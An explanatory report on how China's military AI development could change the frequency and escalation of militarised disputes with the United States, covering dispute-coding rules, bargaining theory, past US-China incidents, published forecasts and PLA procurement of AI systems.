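# How China's progress in AI could change the risk of militarised disputes with the United States

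## What a militarised dispute is and why states get into one

A militarised interstate dispute is a set of linked incidents in which one state explicitly threatens, displays or uses military force against another, short of war. Political scientists use the category because wars are rare, while lesser armed confrontations, such as a fleet sent as a warning, a blockade or a skirmish between border guards, are fairly common. The United States and China have had a number of these disputes, though they have not been at war with each other since the Korean armistice of 1953. Chinese companies and the Chinese armed forces are developing artificial intelligence quickly, which could change both how often the two countries confront each other and how violent those confrontations become. AI may make disputes more frequent but less violent, or the reverse, so it helps to start with a strict definition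 of a dispute and a working theory of why states start one.

### The definition and its edges

In a militarised dispute, one state explicitly directs a threat, display or use of military force, short of war, at another state's government, official representatives, official forces, property or territory. *Militarized Interstate Disputes, 1816–1992* (Jones, Bremer and Singer, 1996) sets out this standard definition, which comes from the Correlates of War Project, an academic collaboration that records conflicts between states back to 1816. The project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* covers the years up to 2014, so anyone classifying a later event has to apply the rules by hand.

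Most borderline cases depend on the word "explicitly" in the definition. *The Dyadic Militarized Interstate Disputes (MIDs) Dataset Version 3.0* (Maoz, Johnson and colleagues, 2019) requires the act to be deliberate, overt and government-sanctioned, on the grounds that states choose their targets on purpose and use force partly to signal their intentions. This excludes a pilot who strays over a border by mistake, a captain who opens fire against orders, and secret sabotage. A drone that crosses a border because of a software fault would presumably be excluded too, although the state whose airspace it entered would have trouble knowing that the crossing was accidental.

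The act must also target a specific state. A government that doubles the size of its navy may frighten its neighbours, but it has not directed force at any particular state.

Acts by official forces against private people generally do not count as militarised disputes. Gibler and Miller (2023), in *Codebook for Protest-Dependent Militarized Interstate Disputes (MIDs), 1816-2014*, reproduce the exceptions from the 1996 rules: seizures inside disputed territory, attacks on international shipping, and the pursuit of rebels across a border. Even these enter the data only if the victims' government responds with military action or protests diplomatically. Gibler and Miller think that cases resting on a protest alone are not conflicts between states. They keep these cases in a separate file and advise other researchers to leave them out.

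The least tidy part of the definition is "short of war", because a dispute that grows into a war stays in the records. The project counts a conflict as a war when sustained battles between the forces of two or more states kill at least 1,000 combatants in total. Maoz and colleagues treat every war as a dispute that reached the top of the scale. In their entry for Germany and the United States in the First World War, the dispute begins in February 1916 with a German threat to declare war and continues through submarine attacks on American ships. It becomes a war only in June 1917, when the first American troops land in France.

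### Hostility levels and the grouping of incidents

Coders assign each dispute a hostility level on a five-point scale, based on its most severe action. *The Militarized Interstate Events (MIE) Codebook, 1816-2014* (Gibler and Miller, 2023) lists the actions that belong to each level.

| Level | Name | Actions at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No militarised action | None; for example, a state that receives a threat and does nothing |
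| 2 | Threat to use force | Threats to use force, blockade, occupy territory, declare war, or use chemical, biological or radiological weapons |
| 3 | Display of force | Show of force, alert, nuclear alert, mobilisation, border fortification, border violation |
| 4 | Use of force | Blockade, occupation of territory, seizure, attack, clash, use of chemical, biological or radiological weapons |
| 5 | War | Sustained battle between organised armed forces |

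The scale is a poor guide to danger. Impounding a single trawler can score 4, while putting nuclear forces on alert scores 3. Gibler and Miller warn against reading the action codes as a ranking. The threats and blockade of the Cuban Missile Crisis in 1962 might have led to a global war, while some clashes in their data were fights over goats and mules that had wandered across a border. Some researchers try to exclude trivial cases by keeping only disputes in which soldiers died. In Gibler and Miller's data, that filter cuts 2,202 confrontations to 532 and removes the missile crisis.

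A dispute may contain one incident or hundreds. Under the rules that Maoz and colleagues describe, two incidents belong to the same dispute if they have the same participants and location, share at least one issue, and occur no more than six months apart. A series of acts by one state against another that never responds also counts as a single dispute. A dispute ends when six months pass without another militarised event, or earlier if the parties reach an agreement (Gibler and Miller, 2023, *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation Endings (MICend) Codebook, 1816-2014*).

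This makes the effect of a new technology harder to measure. If a state starts sending a ship or a drone into the same contested waters every week instead of every three months, the number of incidents rises about thirteenfold, but the number of disputes stays at one.

Allies complicate the count further. Most disputes, 84.6 per cent in the version of the data that Maoz and colleagues used, have one state on each side. In the others, two states count as being in dispute only if one took military action against the other. When the United States sent forces to the Saudi border in 1990, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait, it became the initiator of its dispute with Iraq. The "initiator" is therefore the state that made the first militarised move within the pair, not necessarily the one that caused the trouble. The same rule would apply if American ships came to help an Asian ally under Chinese pressure.

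### Four invented cases

The list of action codes has no separate entries for exercises, patrols or spy flights, so coders have to use the definition to classify them.

Suppose a government holds a live-fire naval exercise off a neighbour's coast and announces that it is a warning against a planned arms purchase. The ships are official, the purpose is public and the announcement names the target. This is a show of force, at level 3. If the government also threatens to sink any vessel carrying the weapons, the dispute stays at level 3, because it is scored by its most severe action.

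Suppose a frigate sails the same route through international waters every month, and a neighbouring state complains. This is not a militarised dispute, however menacing the patrol feels, because neither state has explicitly directed force at the other. If the frigate entered the neighbour's territorial waters to make a point, that would probably count as a border violation, and therefore as a dispute. The neighbour would initiate a dispute if it sent warships with orders to drive the frigate off.

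A spy flight along a foreign coast, outside the other state's airspace, gathers information and threatens nobody, so it is classified the same way as the patrol. A flight through foreign airspace is harder to classify. It violates a border, but a state that flies in secret and denies it afterwards has hardly acted overtly, and coders could reasonably disagree. What happens next may matter more than the flight. If the other side shoots the aircraft down, that is a use of force at level 4. *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation (MIC) Codebook* (Gibler and Miller, 2023) records an attack when coders can tell who began the shooting and a clash when they cannot. An accidental collision between the spy plane and an interceptor would not meet the requirement that the act be deliberate, though the two governments might well disagree about whether it was an accident.

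The last case is a navy that seizes a merchant ship belonging to citizens of another country. Under the protest rule, the classification depends on how the owners' government responds. If it protests, the seizure counts as a use of force, level 4, in the original data. If it says nothing, perhaps because the cargo is embarrassing, the seizure does not count as a dispute. If it sends a destroyer to confront the navy that made the seizure, the incident becomes an ordinary confrontation between two states.

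### Why states fight when both would lose by it

War is puzzling because both governments lose lives, ships and money to reach a settlement they could have agreed on at the start. James Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* gave the puzzle the form that most scholars now use.

Imagine that states A and B both want something worth 100 points to each, say control of a stretch of sea. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 points by fighting, whoever wins. Fighting is then worth 50 minus 10, or 40 points, to either state. A will accept any split that gives it at least 40 points, and B also needs at least 40, so B can let A have as much as 60. Both states therefore prefer any split that gives A between 40 and 60 points to fighting, and this set of settlements is the bargaining range. Its width, 20 points, is the sum of the two states' losses from fighting.

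A range of acceptable deals still exists when one side is stronger. If A had a 70 per cent chance of winning, the range would run from 60 to 80, as wide as before. B would get a worse deal, but would still prefer it to war. As long as both sides would lose something by fighting and agree on the odds, there is some bargain they both prefer to war. Fearon gave two main explanations for why states fail to reach one.

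The first is private information. One side knows something about its own strength or resolve that the other does not, and has reason to misrepresent it. Suppose a war would do A either 10 or 30 points of harm, depending on how much loss its leaders can bear, and only A knows which. B makes the offer. A tough A refuses anything under 40, while a soft A would settle for 20. If B offers 40, it keeps 60 for certain. If B offers 20, it keeps 80 when A is soft, and gets a war worth 40 when A is tough. The low offer is better for B on average if B thinks A is more likely to be soft than tough. B may therefore knowingly accept a risk of war of nearly 50 per cent, even though a peaceful deal was available in either case. A cannot convince B that it is tough just by saying so, because a soft A would say the same to get 40 instead of 20.

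A commitment problem arises when a deal fails because one side will later be able and tempted to break it. This can happen even when both sides are fully informed. If whoever strikes first in the original example wins 70 per cent of the time, a surprise attack is worth 60 points to the attacker, and no division of 100 gives both states 60. They could sign a treaty that splits the sea equally, but each would know that the other could gain 10 points by breaking it with a surprise attack. In this example, the bargaining range disappears once striking first raises the chance of victory above 60 per cent. A rival that expects to be much stronger in ten years creates the same problem more slowly, because it cannot bind itself today not to demand more then.

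Fearon also considered a third possibility, that some prizes cannot be divided. He gave it less weight because governments can usually offer something else in compensation. People who regard a territory as sacred may not accept such an offer.

A more general objection is that the model treats each state as a single decision-maker that suffers the damage from its wars, when leaders often don't suffer it themselves. If A's ruler would personally lose nothing by fighting, the lowest offer that ruler will accept rises from 40 to 50, which removes half of the bargaining range. A ruler who expected a war to save their job might reject every offer in the range.

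### Threats and displays are part of the bargaining

In Fearon's model, war happens when bargaining breaks down, and it settles the matter by force. Most militarised disputes do not settle the matter this way. A threat destroys nothing, and a show of force usually does not change who holds what is in dispute. States do both while they are still bargaining, which changes what the model can explain.

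Two states can get into a dispute even when both know that there are deals they would each prefer to war, so a dispute is not evidence that they failed to see this bargaining range. If the range runs from 40 to 60 percent of what is at stake, either side may still send ships to get a better deal within it. The bargaining model predicts little about where in the range they will settle, and much of coercion is an attempt to influence that.

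Private information, which explains why bargaining fails in the account of war, also plays a different role in a dispute, where a display may be an attempt to reveal it. A state that cannot prove its resolve in words can do something that an irresolute state would find too damaging or too risky. In the example above, a soft A gains 20 points if B takes it for a tough one, so a display that would lose a soft A fewer than 20 points gives B little reason to change its mind.

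A military display can improve a state's bargaining position even when it reveals nothing about the state's resolve, because ships already on the scene fight better than ships in port. If a deployment raises A's chance of winning from 50 to 60 per cent, the bargaining range moves from 40–60 to 50–70, and A can expect a better deal. B then has a reason to send its own ships. Once both fleets are in place, a new commitment problem may appear, because each side now has something to gain by firing first.

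Militarised disputes can lower the risk of war as well as raise it. A state may offer its rival more in a settlement if a confrontation convinces it that the rival is tough. But a confrontation that looks the same from outside may raise the risk by leaving the two sides' crews at close quarters and both governments facing publics that will not forgive a retreat.

### Onset and escalation

Onset is the start of a dispute, and escalation is its move to a more violent level. The chance of war depends on both, and they can move in opposite directions, as some invented figures show. If two states have two disputes in a decade, each with a 5 per cent chance of turning into war, their chance of at least one war is just under 10 per cent. A technology that makes confrontations easier to start but keeps people out of the line of fire might lead to six disputes, each with a 1 per cent chance of war.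 The overall risk would then fall to just under 6 per cent, even though the number of disputes had tripled. A technology that gives an advantage to whoever shoots first might make governments so wary that they have only one dispute in the decade, but raise the overall risk because that dispute has a 15 per cent chance of turning into war.

Whether a dispute starts depends largely on what a government hopes to gain, and stands to lose, from a threat or display of force. Whether it then escalates depends more on how much time leaders have, whether anyone has died, whether leaders can tell an accident from an attack, and whether waiting is dangerous. A new weapon or source of intelligence can easily improve one of these conditions and worsen another.

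Selection also affects how often disputes escalate. If fear of a technology keeps states out of minor disputes, the disputes that still occur will tend to be ones both sides care about a great deal. A larger share of them will escalate, even if the technology has made no individual dispute more dangerous. A researcher who looked only at that share would wrongly conclude that it had.

The historical data are less reliable on how disputes escalate than on whether they begin. In *An Analysis of the Militarized Interstate Dispute (MID) Dataset, 1816-2001*, Gibler, Miller and Little spent five years rechecking the original cases and recommended dropping 251 of them, more than a tenth of the total. The known predictors of whether a dispute begins still held after the corrections. But when Gibler, Miller and Little reran three published studies of how disputes escalate, how long they last and whether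 the target retaliates, the results changed substantially, and some conclusions reversed.

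## The record of disputes between China and the United States

*Summary Statistics of the Militarized Interstate Confrontation Truly Dyadic, Dyad-Year (MIC-TDD) Data* (Gibler and Miller, 2023) ranks the United States and China eighth among pairs of states for the period 1816 to 2014, with 51 "confrontation-years". Syria and Israel come first with 75, the United States and Russia have 61, and China and Japan have 56.

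A confrontation that lasts three years counts as three confrontation-years, and two separate confrontations in the same year count as two. India and Pakistan, for example, have 62 confrontation-years, but these fell in only 51 calendar years. China and the United States have 51 confrontation-years, so they had at most 51 confrontations, and probably fewer.

The Correlates of War Project releases version 5 of its data as files of individual disputes, without a tally for each pair of states, and Gibler and Miller do not divide their total by period or hostility level. The outline of the record is well known, however. American gunboats patrolled Chinese rivers before 1949. The Korean War of 1950–53 is the only dispute at hostility level 5. Crises over islands in the Taiwan Strait followed in 1954–55 and 1958, and Chinese forces shot down several American aircraft during the Vietnam War. After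 President Nixon's visit in 1972, the two governments had a common enemy in the Soviet Union, and there was little trouble until the 1990s.

In *Gibler-Miller-Little (GML) MID Data*, Gibler, Miller and Little now recommend removing 373 disputes from the original files, almost 15 per cent of the total for all countries. Some contain no militarised incident that fits the rules, some duplicate other disputes, and for 19 they found no source to corroborate the original entry. Another 34 per cent need major changes, for example to their dates, deaths or hostility level. The 51 confrontation-years should not be cut by 15 per cent, because they were counted from the successor to the corrected data, and because errors may not be spread evenly across pairs of states.

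### Taiwan, 1995–96

China claims Taiwan, which governs itself. The United States recognises the government in Beijing, but sells arms to Taiwan and keeps unofficial ties with it. In May 1995 President Bill Clinton gave Taiwan's president, Lee Teng-hui, a visa to speak at Cornell University, after the secretary of state had assured China's foreign minister that Lee would not get one.

*Averting Escalation and Avoiding War* (Gunness and Saunders 2022), which draws on interviews with 29 former officials and experts from the United States and Taiwan, concludes that the visit triggered the crisis but was not its underlying cause. Chinese leaders saw the visit as the latest of several steps towards Taiwanese independence. *The 1995–96 Taiwan Strait Confrontation* describes a similar fear in Beijing that Washington would keep revising its policy until Taiwan felt safe enough to declare sovereignty.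 This is close to a commitment problem, because Beijing had little reason to trust American assurances about the future when one had just been broken.

China first cancelled visits and recalled its ambassador. In July 1995 the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, fired six ballistic missiles into a patch of sea about 80 miles from Taiwan. According to Gunness and Saunders, the generals had also offered a more aggressive option. China held naval exercises in August. Clinton and the Chinese president, Jiang Zemin, repaired relations at a summit in October, but in November, shortly before Taiwan's legislative elections, the PLA rehearsed a landing with 17,000 troops. The United States responded mildly each time, and the PLA seems to have concluded that the next response would be mild too.

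On 8 March 1996, two weeks before Taiwan's first democratic presidential election, Chinese missiles landed less than 50 miles from the island's main northern and southern ports. President Clinton sent two aircraft carrier groups. His advisers thought two would show more resolve than one, but they kept both out of the Taiwan Strait because entering it seemed too provocative. President Lee Teng-hui won the election with 54 per cent of the vote, the PLA finished its exercises and withdrew, and Taiwan cancelled its own exercises at American request.

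Under the project's rules, the exercises count as one dispute because no gap between them lasted six months. The dispute began between China and Taiwan. The United States took no military action until March 1996, so it would count as the initiator against China. Because no party fired on another, the dispute is classed as level 3, a display of force.

The 1995–96 Taiwan Strait crisis did not escalate further partly because each side could judge the other's intentions. American intelligence agencies largely agreed that China was planning a show of force, and the PLA was in no position to invade. Taiwan also had two senior sources inside the PLA's logistics department. Taiwan's small outlying islands were more vulnerable, and its analysts believed at one stage that they had specific intelligence of a plan to seize one. Their American counterparts do not remember sharing that worry. Gunness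 and Saunders expect a future crisis to be harder to interpret, because the PLA could now turn an exercise into something much worse.

### Three encounters at close quarters

On 1 April 2001 a US Navy EP-3 was collecting electronic signals about 70 miles off Hainan, an island province in southern China, when a Chinese fighter intercepted it and the two collided. The Chinese pilot died. The American crew made an emergency landing on Hainan, where China held them for 12 days, according to EBSCO's *USNS Impeccable Incident, March 2009* (2021). The standoff ended when the American ambassador wrote in a letter that the United States was very sorry for the pilot's death and for the landing without clearance. This wording let Beijing present the letter as an apology while Washington could say that it had admitted no fault. China returned the aircraft in pieces that summer.

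The collision would not meet the project's test, assuming neither pilot intended it. China's detention of a military crew and aircraft looks more like a seizure, which is level 4, though the plane had landed without permission.

Another confrontation took place in the same waters on 8 March 2009. Jamestown Foundation's *Maritime Confrontation Highlights Troubled State of China-U.S. Defense Diplomacy* recounts, from American statements, that five Chinese vessels interfered with the USNS Impeccable, an unarmed American surveillance ship, about 75 miles south of Hainan. They crowded the ship, and crewmen tried to hook the sonar equipment it was towing. Two of the five were trawlers. Mastro, a political scientist who studied the case, notes that a navy intelligence ship and a fisheries patrol vessel also took part, although the Chinese government denied organising the interference. Washington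 then sent a destroyer to the area. The incident fits level 3 fairly well because both sides had official ships present.

The dispute was over what foreign militaries may do in the exclusive economic zone, the belt of sea up to 200 nautical miles from the coast in which a state controls fishing and minerals. The two governments hardly disagreed about what had happened, and China's defence ministry called the harassment normal law enforcement, according to CSIS, a Washington think tank. China says foreign military surveillance in the zone needs its permission. The United States says the law of the sea allows such surveillance anywhere beyond the 12-mile limit of territorial waters, as the Carnegie Endowment (2009) explains. Each side therefore thinks it is defending an existing right. American ships and aircraft had often worked in the zone without incident, and nobody in Washington was sure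 why China objected when it did.

On 5 December 2013 the cruiser USS Cowpens was watching China's first aircraft carrier in the South China Sea when a Chinese warship cut across its bow and stopped, forcing the Cowpens to manoeuvre to avoid a collision. Officers on the two sides spoke by radio and the ships parted. The American defense secretary called the Chinese manoeuvre irresponsible, and China's defence ministry said its ship had followed proper procedures. The manoeuvre was deliberate and dangerous, but whether it was a display of force or just bullying seamanship is a matter of judgment. Nobody was killed or captured, so the governments had little to negotiate over.

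### From 2014 to late 2026

The data end in 2014. The strongest candidates for a militarised dispute since then are from 2016, when China seized an American underwater drone, and 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The near-boarding of a Chinese ship in 2026 is another possible case.

Risky intercepts are much more common. The Pentagon counted more than 180 of them against American aircraft between autumn 2021 and autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. American officials reported a drop after the two presidents agreed in November 2023 to restore military contacts. Defence officials met in April 2024 to discuss unsafe incidents (Baldor, *US-Chinese military talks resume on safety in the air and at sea*, 2024). There is less official information about the period since then. The Pentagon's most recent annual report on the PLA appeared in December 2025 but covers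 events only to the start of that year (The Tribune, *Chinese military threat grows, according to Pentagon report*, 2026). James Adams, head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, has since told Congress that dangerous Chinese manoeuvres in the air and at sea continue (UNIAN, *Китай нарощує ракетний арсенал для рішучої бійки за Тайвань*).

China and the United States have many opportunities for military disputes. A Chinese research group counted about 1,200 missions by large American reconnaissance aircraft over the South China Sea in 2025, or more than three a day, according to Global Times' *US military maintaining high-intensity South China Sea operations raises risks* (2026).

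Routinely escorting a spy plane would not count as a militarised dispute, and neither would one pilot's recklessness. American officials have described the 180 intercepts of 2021–23 as a centrally directed campaign to make the United States stop the surveillance flights. If they are right, the intercepts meet the definition, but they would probably count as a single dispute because so little time passed between them.

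China held large exercises around Taiwan in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island. The White House kept an aircraft carrier in the region but postponed a missile test to avoid raising tension. Adams told Congress that China's 2025 drills rehearsed a blockade and attacks on energy infrastructure. Such drills are directed at Taiwan, so they become disputes with the United States only if American forces act against China or Chinese forces act against American forces.

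Zhang (2026) reported in *Why PLA jet sorties near Taiwan dropped to a 3-year low* that Chinese military flights near Taiwan fell by half in the first six months of 2026, to a three-year low, while coastguard patrols increased. Such patrols are a typical grey-zone action, meaning coercion kept below the level expected to bring an armed response. Chinese military activity then surged across the Western Pacific in October and November. Yang (2026), in *What China’s Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn’t*, thinks the surge was probably several overlapping operations rather than one coordinated exercise. That would make it harder to tell which state, if any, it was directed at.

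In the South China Sea, China's disputes with American allies often draw in the United States. In August 2025, two Chinese government ships collided while chasing a Philippine coastguard vessel near Scarborough Shoal, a reef that China and the Philippines both claim. Two days later an American destroyer, the USS Higgins, sailed close to the shoal. China's military said it had driven the ship away, which the US Navy denied. The United States presents such voyages as legal protests against excessive claims to the sea. Anyone classifying this voyage for a dataset of militarised disputes would have to decide whether it also violated a border and, if it did, which country's border that was.

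The table applies the project's rules to these cases. Its own coders have not classified anything after 2014.

| Episode | What set it off | Likely level between the US and China |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan Strait, 1995–96 | Lee's visit to the US | 3 |
| EP-3, 2001 | US surveillance flight | 4, for holding the crew and aircraft |
| Impeccable, 2009 | US surveillance ship | 3 |
| Cowpens, 2013 | US ship watching a Chinese carrier | 3 or none |
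| Underwater drone, 2016 | US ocean survey | 4 |
| Intercepts, 2021–23 | US surveillance flights | 3 or none |
| Taiwan exercises, 2022 | Pelosi's visit to Taiwan | 3 or none |
| Balloon, 2023 | Chinese balloon over the US | 4 |
| Scarborough Shoal, 2025 | China's dispute with the Philippines | 3 or none |

Six of the nine episodes began with one side watching or surveying the other's forces, coast or territory. Only two concerned Taiwan, but one of them is the only episode in which an American president sent carriers towards a Chinese military operation. Surveillance seems to be the main way disputes start, while Taiwan seems to pose the greater danger of escalation. Disputed waters and American allies are usually involved together. The United States claims none of the disputed reefs, but it has promised to defend the Philippines and has said that this promise covers attacks on Philippine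 forces in the South China Sea.

### From a count to a yearly rate

The past record of disputes between China and the United States is a better guide to how often they will have disputes in future than the rate of war across all pairs of countries. IGCC's *Revenge of the Experts* points out that the rate across all pairs is almost useless to a forecaster, because most pairs have nothing to fight about.

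This still leaves a wide range of possible rates. The project treats China as a member of the state system from 1860, so 51 confrontation-years imply at most one confrontation every three years on average. If all 51 had fallen after the founding of the People's Republic in 1949, the maximum would be 0.77 a year. The table gives lower rates for the 32 years from 1995 to 2026, with 0.16 a year for the five firmest cases and 0.28 for all nine, though a list of well-known episodes will miss minor ones. A rate of 0.5 a year, or one dispute every two years, is therefore an illustration within the plausible range and may be high for recent decades.

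If disputes occur independently and at a steady rate (a Poisson process), the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−r), where r is the yearly rate and e is about 2.718. At 0.5 disputes a year, the chance is 39 per cent. If Chinese AI raised the rate by a fifth, to 0.6, the chance would be 45 per cent.

Those six percentage points would matter to a government, but researchers could not detect them in ten years of data. The expected number of disputes in a decade is five at the old rate and six at the new one, and chance alone makes the number vary by two or three in either direction. The probability of six or more disputes in a decade is 38 per cent at the old rate and 55 per cent at the new one, so six disputes would be only weak evidence that the rate had risen.

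To keep the risk of a false alarm below 5 per cent, a researcher could conclude that the rate of disputes had risen only after a decade with ten or more. The chance of seeing that many in a decade would be 8 per cent if the true rate had risen by a fifth, and 54 per cent if it had doubled. The researcher would need about 330 years of data to have a four-in-five chance of detecting an increase of a fifth.

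Detecting a change in the rate of disputes is harder than this arithmetic suggests, because nobody knows the old rate exactly. Disputes also cluster, since one crisis can provoke the next, and a change of president or an election in Taiwan could shift the rate by more than a fifth in the same decade. A claim that AI has already made disputes more or less common therefore has to rest on evidence about how particular technologies change what governments and crews do, rather than on the number of disputes.

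### Forecasts of a clash

Forecasters have published estimates for several versions of the question, and much of the difference between the estimates comes from how each version is worded. The figures below are the latest found for each version, and some are more than a year old.

*Will there be a US-China war before 2035?* (MetaculusOutlooks and TomL, 2021) is the broadest version of the question on the forecasting platform Metaculus. In mid-November 2025 the forecast was 15 per cent, with 575 people taking part. The forecast for a related question, on "active warfare" between the two countries before 2027, was 2.5 per cent. A 15 per cent chance over about nine years is roughly 1.8 per cent a year. If there were 0.5 disputes a year and every war grew out of a dispute, about one dispute in 28 would end in war.

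These numbers are only modestly reliable. Forecasters on the same platform also gave a 15 per cent chance of war before 2050, which would imply no risk in the 15 years after 2035. Yet in early 2025, 79 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 44.5 per cent chance that armed conflict between the two countries would kill at least 100 people before 2050. A clash can kill 100 people without becoming a war, but that hardly seems enough to explain a threefold gap. Small groups answer these questions separately, so their forecasts need not be consistent.

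A prediction market listed by Struct lets traders bet on whether a "military encounter" will occur by 31 December 2026. The encounter must involve a use of force, such as an exchange of gunfire or deliberate ramming that does significant damage, and warning shots do not count. None of the four crises from 1995 to 2013 would have met that standard, so disputes could be frequent even when the price in such a market is low.

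Other estimates concern the events most likely to draw the United States in. In a version released in March 2026, Hu, Kamel and Story (2025), in *U.S.-China Nuclear Escalation Risk*, reported expert forecasts for the period to 2030:

| Event by 2030 | Probability |
|---|---|
| China dislodges a rival claimant from a South China Sea outpost | 15% |
| China and the Philippines fight, with 100 or more deaths | 11% |
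| A large-scale military contingency across the Taiwan Strait | 11% |
| A nuclear exchange between the United States and China | 1.3% |

In the model, the chance of a nuclear exchange is 1.2 per cent if China makes no attempt to take over Taiwan and only 2 per cent if it succeeds. The published figures are consistent with a regional war affecting nuclear risk only by making the United States more likely to station nuclear weapons in the region. A war over Taiwan could turn nuclear in other ways, so the 2 per cent figure probably understates the danger once fighting has begun.

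American intelligence agencies judged in their annual assessment of 18 March 2026 that China does not plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 and has no fixed timetable for unification, according to Folhapress' *China não deve invadir Taiwan em 2027, diz inteligência dos EUA* (2026). They gave no probability of an invasion, but said that Chinese leaders regard a landing as extremely difficult, with a high risk of failure, especially if the United States intervened.

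Statistical models trained on dispute data give much higher figures because they count much smaller events. The Strategist's *Predicting global conflicts* describes one that put the chance of a low-intensity military conflict between China and Taiwan at about 75 per cent over ten years. *Modelling puts China and US conflict risks at almost 50pc*, by Joye, who works at an investment firm, reports the estimate in its title. Models of this kind can count a threat as a "conflict", so that estimate does not mean an even chance of war.

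## What China is building and how far it has got

Any effect AI has on these disputes depends on what Chinese forces can use, which is still much less than Chinese leaders have called for. The leaders have published their goals, the PLA has advertised thousands of AI-related purchases, and its officers often write about AI, but public evidence about which systems work is much harder to find.

### The goals and their dates

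In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a national plan for AI. The council wanted China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Most of the plan concerned science and industry, but the council also wanted AI to support military command, wargaming and equipment.

The PLA has set goals for its centenary in 2027, aims to have "basically" completed its modernisation by 2035, and hopes to be a world-class force by the middle of the century. In 2020 Xi Jinping, China's leader, described the route to modernisation as mechanisation, informatisation and intelligentisation. *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, explains how each stage builds on the one before. An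 army first acquires modern weapons in quantity, then connects them so that they produce usable data, and then needs AI to manage the data and automate some of the weapons. The PLA is working on the second and third stages at the same time.

Alongside these military goals, China has a civilian programme called "AI Plus". In August 2025 the State Council said it wanted the "penetration rate" of AI agents and AI-equipped devices to pass 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The rate is a loose measure of how widely people and firms use them. Chinese factories already use AI to manage their stock, and Wang and colleagues expect the PLA to apply the same methods to its own supplies.

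Xi returned to the subject on 30 July 2026, at a study session on defence modernisation held by the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership body. According to Xinhua's Chinese account, he devoted one sentence to AI, calling for more military use of uncrewed and intelligent technology, further work on networked information systems, and the gradual construction of an "intelligentized" military system. Xinhua's shorter English report, *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026), omits the sentence, but Gokce (2026) paraphrased it in *China's Xi urges modernization of national defense, armed forces*. The word "gradual" suggests that Xi does not think the system is nearly finished.

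### What the PLA has asked to buy

PLA units often publish descriptions of what they want from industry and invite companies to bid. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China's Military AI Wish List*, studied more than 9,000 such requests related to AI from 2023 and 2024. All three work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University.

The researchers used a list of keywords and a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, to pick the requests out of a larger set of procurement documents. The model classified documents by whether they concerned AI and translated those that did. The researchers then read much of the collection themselves, checking the Chinese originals. They concentrated on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and left most of the requests for robots, vehicles, chips and satellites to later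 studies.

Their definition of "AI-related" includes data collection, virtual reality equipment and hardware that might one day run AI, so the figure of 9,000 does not measure how many AI weapons the PLA is developing. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems.

Some units wanted AI decision support systems, meaning software that gathers and interprets data or proposes options but leaves the decision to a commander. One asked for a program that would sort past events by time, place and circumstances and predict how similar events would develop. Another wanted software to help commanders plan responses to major international events. A third asked for a way to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

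The PLA was persistently interested in finding American ships and submarines. Several units wanted software to combine readings from different sensors and track surface ships. Others wanted to learn normal traffic patterns from the position signals that most vessels broadcast, so they could spot unusual movements. For underwater use, the PLA asked for AI that could recognise a vessel from its sound, improve torpedo homing and build three-dimensional images of small objects. It also wanted to predict water temperature and map salinity and background noise. Temperature and salinity bend the path of sound in water, so knowing them helps a navy use its sonar more effectively.

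These requests bear on how disputes start, because most recent episodes between the two countries began with one side watching the other. If the PLA can find an American ship sooner, it has more chances to send ships or aircraft to meet it. But it may also have less need to send them just to see what is there, which would prevent some encounters.

For space operations, the PLA wanted algorithms to work out satellites' orbits, detect changes in them and observe high-orbit satellites from lower ones. It also asked for tools to interfere with satellite communications. The requests were short, and Probasco and colleagues could not always tell whether "algorithm" meant AI or ordinary orbital mechanics, or whether "target" meant something to attack or something to observe.

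The requests for deepfakes, meaning synthetic images, video or speech that pass for real, were more explicit. One described a searchable library of material in at least ten languages, with tools to replace faces in videos and generate false scenes with sound. The PLA also wanted to detect other people's deepfakes, and one unit asked for four detection models and three sets of test data.

Most of the contracts were small, and many gave the supplier only three to six months, so the PLA was probably paying for prototypes and expected some to fail. Probasco and colleagues do not know which products worked or whether any unit adopted them. They had no access to classified purchases and did not count the requests by type, so their remarks about what was common are impressions from reading. Those impressions would be hard to check because the documents are no longer online and the study does not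 cite them individually.

A request can also point to a weakness, because a navy that advertises for software to recognise submarines probably does not have any it trusts.

### What PLA authors admit

Wang and colleagues read more than 100 articles published between January 2024 and July 2025 in 16 journals and newspapers with links to the PLA, as well as public statements by senior officers. A recurring hope in the articles is that AI will shorten the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Two members of an air defence brigade proposed that commanders stop assigning weapons in advance. Commanders would instead publish a list of targets in real time, and software would compare the available weapons and assign one to each target, much as a taxi app assigns drivers.

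Many of the same authors describe obstacles. The PLA has few examples of complex air combat and few good underwater recordings for training models. Researchers suggest using simulated data instead, but a real opponent may not behave as the simulation's programmers expect. Swarms and shared targeting also depend on fast, reliable communications between machines. The number of papers on bandwidth, delay and interference suggests that the PLA has not solved this problem.

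Other PLA writers worry that officers will not use the software well. An officer has to ask the system sensible questions and recognise a bad answer, and the PLA already complains that many of its officers struggle to judge a situation or deal with surprises. An enemy might feed the system false signals, maps or videos. The system might also produce false information on its own, or draw a commander's attention away from possibilities it had not identified. Some analysts expect that AI will change the uncertainty commanders face in war but not remove it.

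These admissions deserve some weight because they run against the official enthusiasm. But researchers have a professional interest in describing problems as unsolved, and Wang and colleagues caution that journals may not reflect what units do. In PLA publications, they found only conceptual discussion of faster decisions and cooperation between machines in combat, but many more concrete reports about supplies, training and education.

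Wang and colleagues thought in late 2025 that AI was well suited to spotting and classifying targets but too brittle for many tactical decisions. General-purpose models have improved a great deal since then, but a better model would not by itself provide the missing recordings of submarines or air battles.

### On show and in service

Warehouse management is one of the PLA's best-documented everyday uses of AI. Local units of the army, navy and air force all report using it to manage stock, and they are moving towards fully automated warehouses. In a crisis over Taiwan, distributing supplies faster could let the PLA mobilise with less warning.

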